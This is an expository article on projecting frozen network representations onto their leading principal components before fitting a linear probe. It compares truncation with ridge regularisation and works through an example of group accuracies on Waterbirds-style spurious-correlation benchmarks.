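# Truncating learned representations before a linear probe to reduce reliance on spurious correlations

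## Linear probes, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

In a neural network that classifies images or text, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to reach a decision. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on this representation while the network itself stays fixed. Adapting a pretrained network to a new use with a probe takes little compute, because only one layer of weights has to be fitted. However, a probe can rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. One remedy is to compress the representation before fitting the probe, keeping only the directions along which it varies most.

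Write $x_i$ for the representation of the $i$-th training example, a vector of $p$ numbers centred so that each averages zero over the data, and $y_i$ for its label, either +1 or −1. The probe is a weight vector $w$, and its prediction is the sign of $w^\top x_i$ (plus an intercept, omitted here). Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the usual fitting objective, the L2-regularised logistic loss, as

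$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right) + \tau \lVert w \rVert_2^2 .$$

The product $y_i w^\top x_i$ is positive when the prediction is right. The logarithm is close to zero when the product is large and positive, is about 0.69 when the product is zero, and grows steadily as the prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The second term penalizes the squared length of $w$, and the constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using a pattern that holds for 95% of the training examples lowers the loss whether the pattern is a good or a bad reason for predicting the label.

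### Waterbirds and three other benchmarks

The standard illustration of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by recognising either the bird or the background.

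The bird's appearance is an invariant feature (some papers say "core feature"), because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the picture comes from. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In this literature, "feature" can mean either a single entry of the representation or a property of the input, such as the background. A property of the input usually affects many entries at once.

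Three more benchmarks appear often. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to say whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a race or a religion. The counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

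| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Size of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | "follows from", with negation | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 (4.7%) |

Papers use two versions of CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues merge all the identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups, while other papers measure accuracy on sixteen overlapping groups. Accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

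### Groups and the two accuracies

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, and in-domain accuracy is average accuracy on new data from the training distribution. The two can differ widely. An invented example compares two classifiers on 1,000 test images in roughly the Waterbirds proportions. One uses only the background, and the other uses only the bird and gets 90% of every group right.

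| Group | Images | Background classifier, correct | Bird classifier, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 760 | 760 | 684 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Waterbird on water | 190 | 190 | 171 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |

The background classifier has 95% in-domain accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, while the bird classifier has 90% on both. Choosing between them by in-domain accuracy would therefore favor the background classifier.

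Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss, and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The same networks had classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so their training accuracy did not show which groups they would do badly on.

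Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. To correct for this when computing in-domain accuracy, they weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data. Not every paper does this. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports an average accuracy on Waterbirds that rises from 91.2% to 93.5% after a repair to the last layer. When the paper's group accuracies are weighted by training share, the average instead falls from 98.1% to 95.3%.

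### Why intervene at the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier on the representation. When a network relies on the background to classify a bird, the representation may contain too little information about the bird, or it may contain information about both while the last layer gives the background too much weight. Training a new probe on the same representation can fix only the second problem.

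In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that a network that relies on spurious correlations has usually learned the relevant features but makes little use of them. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested it with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% with grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any minority images went from 38.4% to 94%, so it too had learned to recognise birds.

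Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this. It involves training the network as usual, discarding its last layer, and fitting a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, where the background no longer predicts the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues used an L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, instead of the L2 penalty above, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. In-domain accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by about four to five points on the others.

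A companion study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels throughout training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for the ordinary network and 90.6% for the group DRO network. With new last layers, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Most of group DRO's advantage had therefore come from better last-layer weights on much the same features.

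*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) narrowed these conclusions by varying the share of minority examples separately in the training set and in the held-out set. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two, so the improvement comes mainly from the balanced data rather than from refitting the probe. Truncation is appealing because it needs no group labels, but it must then use the variance of the representation, instead of balanced data, to identify unreliable features.

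The representation itself can also be at fault. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which the invariant feature predicts the label with noise of variance $\eta_{core}^2$, and the spurious feature follows the label with noise of variance $\eta_{spu}^2$. The best predictor on the training data gives the invariant feature a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

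of the weight. With little noise in the invariant feature, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and retraining works. If its noise variance is three times that of the spurious feature, $\alpha$ is only a quarter. A new last layer must then scale the signal up, and it scales up the useless spurious part along with it. In experiments with images, Ye and colleagues found that training under such conditions left features that were worse for probing than the pretrained ones it had started from. Waterbirds is an easy case by this measure, since the bird determines the label exactly and the background is wrong 5% of the time.

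Deep feature reweighting had more difficulty with skin-lesion photographs. In the medical dataset that Le and colleagues used, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones do, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images for testing. Reweighting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. In activation maps, some of the neurons that kept a large weight appeared to respond to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, though Le and colleagues question how reliable these maps are.

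Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured such mixing more directly. Their test images combine a handwritten digit (the spurious part) with a photograph of an object (the invariant part). Chew and Wang swapped one part at a time and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the effect in an ordinarily trained network, 81.6% after deep feature reweighting and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation. They trace most of the mixing to a pooling step that averages over all positions in the image. Replacing that step with a trained attention layer brought the photograph's share to 95.2%, but this requires access to the network before pooling, which a probe on the final representation does not have. Their main experiments start from random weights, so pretrained networks may mix the spurious and invariant parts less.

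Scarce data is a separate difficulty. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than deep feature reweighting and group DRO. The validation sets had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. This problem would affect any method that needs tuning, including truncation, which requires choosing how many directions to keep.

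### Variance, principal components and the SVD

A neuron that responds to both bird and background may still be useful to a probe, because the weights on several neurons can cancel the background's contribution. This requires some direction in the representation, meaning a weighted combination of its entries, that separates bird from background. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is one way to choose directions without using the labels.

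Suppose the representation has only two entries, so each example is a point in the plane, and take the four invented examples (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both entries average zero, so the variance of each, which measures its spread, is the sum of its squared values divided by one less than the number of examples. This is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 6.7, for each entry. The covariance uses the product of the two entries instead of the square, which gives (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 5.3. It is positive because the two entries tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two places.

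When plotted, the points lie along two diagonals, a long one rising to the right and a short one falling to the right. These diagonals are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The variance along each diagonal is its eigenvalue, which is 12 for the long diagonal and about 1.3 for the short one. The eigenvalues sum to the same total as the two original variances, so the long diagonal accounts for 90% of the total variance. The coordinates along the two diagonals have zero covariance.

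The SVD computes the same directions directly from the data. It factors the matrix $X$, whose rows are the centred examples, as $X = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the directions, the diagonal entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of $S$ are the singular values, and the rows of $US$ give each example's position along the directions. Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix equals $s_j^2/(n-1)$. In the example, the singular values are 6 and 2, which give the same eigenvalues as before, 36/3 and 4/3. On centred data, these directions are the principal components. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the leading directions are those with the largest eigenvalues, while the trailing directions have the smallest. The calculation is the same for a ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds, whose representation has 2,048 entries instead of two.

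Truncation does not use labels. If it keeps only the long diagonal, the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both map to zero, and no probe can tell them apart. This helps if the two images differ only in their background but hurts if they show different birds.

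## How truncation changes a linear probe

Truncation adds one step between extracting the representation and fitting the probe. Statisticians have long used the same step in principal component regression (PCR), which is linear regression on the first $k$ principal components. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, applied it to probes trained on partly wrong labels. Their procedure is typical:

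1. Run the network on the $n$ training inputs and stack the representations as the rows of a feature matrix $H$, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, which gives the centred matrix $X$.
3. Compute the SVD, $X = USV^\top$.
4. Choose the truncation rank $k$ and keep the first $k$ columns of $V$ as a matrix $V_k$.
5. Fit the probe on $XV_k$, which describes each example by $k$ numbers instead of $p$.
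6. For a test input with representation $h$, subtract the training mean $m$, multiply by the same $V_k$ and apply the probe.

Recomputing the SVD on the test data could reorder the directions or flip their signs, and the probe's weights would then multiply the wrong quantities.

If $\theta$ holds the $k$ fitted weights, the score of a test input is $\theta^\top V_k^\top (h - m)$, which equals $(V_k\theta)^\top (h - m)$. The truncated probe is therefore an ordinary probe on the original representation, with weight vector $w = V_k\theta$, and takes no extra compute to run.

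### Full rank and reduced rank

When $k = p$, $V$ keeps every direction and only rotates the features (possibly with a reflection). Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged, since $(V^\top w)^\top (V^\top x) = w^\top x$. It also preserves the length of the weight vector, and so the L2 penalty. The probe with the lowest regularised loss therefore makes the same predictions before and after the rotation. As Wang and Zhang write, full-rank PCA "would merely reparameterize a linear probe". Any effect of truncation must therefore come from the discarded directions.

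This argument fails for the L1 penalty that Kirichenko and colleagues used in deep feature reweighting. The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a norm of 1.41. The choice of axes also affects how much data a probe needs. According to *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023), the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features under an L1 penalty, but at least linearly in the worst case under an L2 penalty. An experiment that combines truncation with an L1 penalty should therefore include a rotated probe at full rank, to separate the effect of rotation from that of truncation.

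Truncation can remove some directions without changing the probe. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that the weights of an L2-penalised linear model always lie in the span of the training examples. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan et al., 2023) probes RegNetY, a network whose representation has 7,392 entries, on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. After centring, those images vary along at most 4,794 directions. An L2-regularised probe gives no weight to the other 2,598, so truncation affects it only when fewer than 4,794 directions are kept.

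For smaller $k$, the weight vector $w = V_k\theta$ must lie in the span of the kept directions, so fitting the truncated probe is the original fitting problem with the constraint that $w$ is perpendicular to every discarded direction. In the four-point example above, keeping only the long diagonal forces the probe to give both entries equal weight. A constraint cannot lower the minimum of the regularised training loss, so even when truncation improves worst-group accuracy, the training fit is no better and usually worse.

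Truncating before fitting can give a different probe from fitting at full rank and then deleting the weights on the removed directions. With squared loss the two probes are the same, because the principal components are uncorrelated, so each one's weight does not depend on the others. With logistic loss, each example's influence on the fit depends on how well all the directions together classify it, so removing some directions usually changes the weights on the rest.

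### What the SVD optimises

The SVD chooses the directions that best reconstruct the features. Multiplying $XV_k$ by $V_k^\top$ turns the $k$ numbers per example back into $p$ and gives the matrix $X_k = U_kS_kV_k^\top$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix $B$ of rank $k$ or less is closer to $X$ in total squared difference:

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(B)\le k} \lVert X - B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X - X_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{j>k} s_j^2 .$$

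The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Eckart and Young proved the result for this norm in 1936, and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged, according to *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015).

*Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (2023) gives a short proof. Let $b_1 \ge \dots \ge b_k$ be the singular values of $B$. Expanding the square gives $\lVert X\rVert_F^2 - 2\langle X, B\rangle + \lVert B\rVert_F^2$, where $\langle X, B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Von Neumann's trace inequality states that this sum is at most $\sum_j s_j b_j$, so

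$$\lVert X - B \rVert_F^2 \ge \sum_{j\le k} (s_j - b_j)^2 + \sum_{j>k} s_j^2 .$$

The first sum is zero only if $B$ has the same $k$ leading singular values as $X$, and $B$ reaches the bound only if it also has the same singular vectors. In the four-point example, the squared singular values are 36 and 4, so keeping one direction leaves a squared error of 4 out of a total of 40.

*Matrix Normal PCA for Interpretable Dimension Reduction and Graphical Noise Modeling* (2019) explains that minimising the reconstruction error gives the same directions as maximising the variance of the kept coordinates. However, *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) notes that these directions are optimal only for error measures that weight all entries equally. The SVD ignores the labels, so discarding a direction with 1% of the variance adds that 1% to the reconstruction error, whether the direction holds random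 noise or the only difference between two kinds of bird.

### Centring, scaling and the choice of data

The ranking depends only on variance, so preprocessing the features differently can change which directions come first. Centring matters most when the mean is far from zero, as it is in a ResNet-50, whose representation averages non-negative values. Suppose we shift all four example points by (10, −10), to (13, −7), (7, −13), (11, −11) and (9, −9). Centring undoes the shift. Without centring, the short diagonal's singular value rises from 2 to about 28, while the long diagonal's stays at 6. Truncating to one direction would then keep the short diagonal, mostly because the mean lies along it.

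Standardising (dividing each entry by its standard deviation) can also reorder the directions. Suppose one entry has variance 100 and is uncorrelated with two others, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The first entry is the leading direction, since the shared direction of the other two has a variance of only 1.8. Standardising reduces the first entry's variance to 1, so the shared direction now leads. Standardising therefore favours patterns that many entries share over patterns that are large in a few.

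Papers differ in whether they standardise features before truncating them. *RoFE* (2026), on classification with few labels, tests a variant that standardises each entry before PCA, while *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026), on combining frozen models, only centres the features before its SVD. Wang and Zhang also only centre them. Holstege and colleagues point out that the result of standardising depends on the coordinates and that standardising leaves the eigenvalues unequal. Standardising also changes an L2-regularised probe even without truncation, so a fair test of truncation needs the same scaling for the truncated and full-rank probes.

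The effect of truncation also depends on which examples are used to compute the SVD. Suppose bird type moves the representation one unit either way along one axis, and background does the same along a perpendicular axis. With equal numbers in all four groups, both axes have variance 1. If bird and background agree in 95% of the images, their correlation is 0.9. The leading direction is then the diagonal along which they agree, with variance 1.9, while the diagonal along which they differ has variance 0.1. Keeping only the leading direction would merge bird and background into a single number. Computing the SVD on balanced data would avoid this, but building a balanced set requires group labels.

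Small groups also have little influence on the directions, because reconstructing them badly adds little to the total error. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) shows that PCA can reconstruct one population worse than another even when the two are the same size.

### Truncation and ridge regression

An L2 penalty already limits the use of trailing directions, which raises the question of what truncation adds. The comparison is exact for squared loss, where the penalised method is ridge regression. It minimises $\lVert y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The fitted values of both methods have the form

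$$\hat{y} = \sum_j f_j \, u_j \, (u_j^\top y),$$

where $u_j$ is the $j$-th column of $U$ and $u_j^\top y$ measures how closely that direction follows the labels. The filter factor $f_j$ is the share of this fit that the method keeps. In truncation it is 1 for the first $k$ directions and 0 for the rest. In ridge regression, as Hastie derives, it is

$$f_j = \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda} .$$

In *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis*, Frostig, Musco and colleagues (2016) describe ridge regression as a smooth version of principal component regression (PCR). They note that PCR assumes small components are noise. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the factors are as follows.

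| Singular value | Truncation, $k = 2$ | Ridge, $\lambda = 9$ | Ridge, $\lambda = 99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Ridge regression multiplies each direction's contribution by a factor that equals one half when the direction's squared singular value is $\lambda$. Reducing the smallest direction's factor to 1% requires $\lambda = 99$, which also makes the middle direction's factor only a sixth of the leading direction's. Truncation at $k = 2$ removes the smallest direction completely and doesn't change the relative weight of the other two. If the leading direction is spurious and the middle one invariant, a strong ridge penalty therefore makes the probe rely relatively more on the spurious direction, while truncation at $k = 2$ does not. Truncation at $k = 1$ would be worse than either because it would keep only the spurious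 direction.

The factors are only a guide for logistic loss, but Holstege and colleagues show that the L2 penalty also has a stronger effect on directions with small eigenvalues under that loss. Many truncated probes, including Wang and Zhang's, keep an L2 penalty on the remaining directions, so they combine both kinds of filter.

Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, compared ridge regression with least squares on a truncated representation, assuming that the labels follow a linear model with independent noise. The truncation discards every direction whose eigenvalue is below the ridge penalty. Excluding the error that noise makes unavoidable, the expected error of truncation is at most four times that of ridge regression. The factor of four comes from directions at the cut-off, where ridge regression halves a direction's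 contribution and so quarters its square.

There is no limit to how much worse ridge regression can do than truncation. In the paper's example, one direction with a large eigenvalue carries all the signal, and many directions with smaller eigenvalues carry none. Ridge regression must either shrink the signal or fit the noise, and truncation does neither. However, the theorem is about error on the training inputs, where a spurious feature still helps prediction, so it guarantees nothing about worst-group accuracy.

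The advantage may not appear in practice either. Wang and Zhang found that when 20% or 40% of the training labels were wrong, a full-rank probe with a well-chosen L2 penalty beat a truncated probe with its own tuned penalty by 0.6 to 2.7 points in all six comparisons.

### Deleting the spurious direction

Truncation could raise worst-group accuracy most directly by removing the spurious feature itself. Suppose that changing the background of an image, with the same bird in front, moves its representation by a vector $\delta$. The probe's score then changes by $w^\top\delta$. Because $w$ lies in the span of $V_k$, only the part of $\delta$ in that span counts:

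$$|w^\top \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert V_k^\top \delta \rVert_2 .$$

If $\delta$ lies entirely in the discarded directions, the score does not change, however strongly the background predicts the label in training. If a small part of $\delta$ remains after truncation, the probe can still use it by giving it a large weight. An L2 penalty discourages large weights, so it can limit the probe's use of the part that remains.

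Truncation helps only if the background lies in trailing directions and the leading ones hold enough information about the bird. Holstege and colleagues instead assume that spurious features tend to have large eigenvalues, in which case truncation would keep the background and might discard information about the bird. Darbinyan and colleagues report that the principal components of pretrained Waterbirds representations usually contain spurious features. When they kept 20 components of a ResNet-50 representation and fitted a probe without regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.3%.

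### Removing the directions used for memorisation

Truncation might also help even if it leaves the spurious feature in place. The argument starts from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). An overparameterised model has enough weights to fit every training example, so it can classify most examples by the spurious feature and memorise the minority examples, fitting each one through details that no other example shares.

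The theoretical model gives each example one invariant feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights then corrects the prediction for that example and barely affects the others, but it lengthens the weight vector. On linearly separable data, logistic regression with a vanishing L2 penalty finds the shortest weight vector that classifies every example with a fixed margin, so it favors solutions that memorize less.

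Sagawa and colleagues compare the cost of relying on each feature. Let $n_{min}$ be the number of minority examples and $\sigma^2$ the expected squared length of a noise vector. For some positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$,

$$\lVert w_{spurious} \rVert_2^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{invariant} \rVert_2^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2} .$$

A probe that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy invariant feature has to memorise a fixed share of all examples. If the invariant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1, it has the wrong sign in about 16% of cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 examples with 50 in the minority, the probe would then have to memorise at least 160 examples instead of 50. This argument assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the invariant one, which Sagawa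 and colleagues acknowledge need not hold.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested the effect on Waterbirds. They computed between 1 and 10,000 random projections of a ResNet-18's frozen representation, set negative values to zero, and fitted an unregularised logistic regression that gave every group equal total weight. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 projections. Models large enough to fit every training example reached 42.4% at best. When they instead discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group, as expected from the argument.

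Applying this to truncation is an inference, because Sagawa and colleagues varied the number of random projections, not principal components. The inference works well in their theoretical model. Under the conditions of their main theorem, noise contributes a variance of at most about 1/360,000 along any direction in the training data, far less than either feature does. Keeping only the top two principal components therefore retains both features and removes nearly all the capacity to memorise.

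Truncation can fail when the noise is stronger. Holstege and colleagues simulated a similar model with 1,000 examples and, in one case, 1,998 noise features. With that many noise features, an ordinary probe uses the noise to fit the minority examples and the spurious feature to classify the rest. Their settings imply that the leading direction is almost purely spurious, with a variance of about 26. The direction that separates the invariant feature from the spurious one has a variance of only about 0.4, while the largest noise directions in a sample of this size reach about 1.2. Truncation would therefore lose much of the invariant feature before it removed those noise directions.

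Preventing memorisation does not by itself make a probe use the invariant feature. The good results for small models came from giving every group equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that with ordinary training, worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, whatever the size of the model. Stronger L2 regularisation helped only when they also reweighted the groups.

The theoretical model shows why. Suppose a probe has only the two features, one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, the spurious feature has no noise, and the invariant feature has noise of variance 1. With equal group weights, the best probe ignores the spurious feature and misclassifies about 16% of every group. Without reweighting, the best probe relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies more than 99% of the minority, because those errors barely affect the average loss. *Spurious Correlations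 in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ordinary training, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on new data from the training distribution. Reweighting removes this advantage but requires group labels.

Truncation reduced memorisation in Wang and Zhang's label-noise experiments. With 40% of the labels wrong, a full-rank probe on ResNet-18 features had a gap of 21.7 points between training and test accuracy, and keeping only 40 directions cut the gap to 4.1. Random projections to the same number of dimensions gave roughly 40–75% of the accuracy gain from PCA, so part of the benefit came from having fewer directions. A probe should not fit wrong labels, but a waterbird on land is correctly labelled, and a probe that can no longer memorise that example may misclassify it.

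## A worked example of group accuracy at each rank

This example uses a representation with only two entries, one invariant and one spurious, so we can work out by hand how truncation affects each group. Sagawa and colleagues used two such features, plus many noise features, in their theoretical model of memorisation. Leaving out the noise features makes memorisation impossible, so every change in accuracy comes from the direction that truncation deletes. The figures below are exact calculations for unlimited training data, not experimental results.

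Let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of training examples. Their correlation is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In Waterbirds terms, $y$ is the kind of bird and $a$ is the background. The two entries of the representation are

$$x_{inv} = y + 0.5\,e, \qquad x_{spu} = g\,(a + 0.5\,e'),$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are independent noise drawn from the standard normal distribution. The factor $g$ changes the size of the spurious entry but not how much information it carries. Other papers use the same device. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, whose illustration is cows on grass and camels on sand, set the factor to 5 so that a model learns the background before the animal.

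### The full-rank probe

Both entries average zero. The first has variance 1 from the label and 0.25 from the noise, and the second has $g^2$ times as much. Because the two noise terms are independent, the covariance comes entirely from the agreement between $y$ and $a$, and equals $0.8g$. The covariance matrix is therefore

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.8g \\ 0.8g & 1.25g^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

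The least-squares probe minimises the average of $(y - w^\top x)^2$. Its weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}b$, where $b = (1,\ 0.8g)$ holds the covariance of each entry with the label. Inverting the matrix gives

$$w_{inv} = \frac{0.61}{0.9225} \approx 0.661, \qquad w_{spu} = \frac{0.2}{0.9225\,g} \approx \frac{0.217}{g}.$$

Doubling $g$ halves the spurious weight, so the score is always $0.661(y + 0.5e) + 0.217(a + 0.5e')$ and the probe's accuracy does not depend on $g$. An L2 penalty would make the accuracy depend on $g$, because it discourages the large weight that a small entry requires.

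Only the relative influence of the two features matters for accuracy, so let $r = g\,w_{spu}/w_{inv}$. Multiply the score by the label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction, and divide by $w_{inv}$. The result has mean $1 + r$ in the two majority groups, where $a = y$, and $1 - r$ in the two minority groups. Its standard deviation is $0.5\sqrt{1+r^2}$ in all four. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$, then

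$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2(1 \pm r)}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right),$$

with the plus sign for the majority groups and the minus sign for the minority groups. The full-rank probe has $r \approx 0.328$, which gives $\Phi(2.52)$, or 99.4%, for the majority and $\Phi(1.28)$, or 89.9%, for the minority. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an in-domain accuracy of 98.5%.

A probe that ignored the spurious feature would have $r = 0$ and an accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, in every group. No linear probe on these two entries has a higher worst-group accuracy. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves the corresponding result for a broader family of two-feature models. Least squares nevertheless uses the spurious feature, because noise gives the invariant entry the wrong sign in 2.3% of cases and the background usually corrects the mistake. Using the spurious feature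 raises in-domain accuracy by 0.7 points but lowers accuracy in the minority groups by 7.8 points.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this conflict between groups can become. In its version, the spurious feature is twice as strong as the invariant one, and the lowest error rate that a single classifier can guarantee for both the majority and the minority is 14.6 percentage points higher than the lowest rate attainable for either group alone.

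### Keeping one direction

At rank 1 the probe has a single weight, which multiplies the example's position along the top eigenvector $v = (v_{inv}, v_{spu})$. That weight is positive here, and its size does not affect the sign of the score. A logistic probe would therefore make the same predictions as least squares. The top eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_1 = 0.625(1+g^2) + \sqrt{\big(0.625(1-g^2)\big)^2 + (0.8g)^2}.$$

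The first row of $\Sigma v = \lambda_1 v$ is $1.25\,v_{inv} + 0.8g\,v_{spu} = \lambda_1 v_{inv}$. Rearranging it gives the relative influence of the spurious feature directly:

$$r = \frac{g\,v_{spu}}{v_{inv}} = \frac{\lambda_1 - 1.25}{0.8}.$$

When the spurious feature is small ($g = 0.3$), the top eigenvalue is 1.299, which is 95% of the total variance, and its eigenvector is (0.980, 0.198). This makes $r$ about 0.061, less than a fifth of its full-rank value. Worst-group accuracy rises from 89.9% to 97.0%, and in-domain accuracy falls from 98.5% to 98.2%.

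**When the features are equal ($g = 1$)**, the eigenvector is (0.707, 0.707), so $r = 1$. In the minority groups, the bird and the background now cancel on average, leaving only noise, so the probe is right half the time. In-domain accuracy is 94.8%.

When the spurious feature is large ($g = 3$), the eigenvector is (0.222, 0.975) and $r$ is about 13. The probe mostly uses the background, so worst-group accuracy is 3.3%. In-domain accuracy is still 88.9% because the background usually matches the label.

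The difference comes from the full-rank probe's weights, which are the sum of a contribution from each principal component. Truncation deletes the second component's contribution. At $g = 0.3$, this helps because that component supplies 78% of the weight on the spurious entry. At $g = 3$, it hurts because the component supplies 93% of the weight on the invariant entry, even though it has only 5.6% of the variance.

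Simulations in the literature tend to use settings where truncation lowers worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues use a factor of 5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5. With no noise features, their settings give a worst-group accuracy of almost 100% at full rank and almost 0% at rank 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a factor of 10. Both papers use large factors to study why ordinary training picks up the spurious feature, so their settings are not evidence of how large such features are in real networks.

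The two-feature calculation omits memorisation. In simulations by Bayat and colleagues, a trained classifier eventually came to rely on the animal instead of the background, but only when there were no noise features. Puli and colleagues found that a probe can memorise the minority examples even when it has fewer weights than examples, in their case with 300 features and 1,000 examples. A full-rank probe that memorises can have far lower minority accuracy than the 89.9% calculated here.

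### Why the top component mixes the features

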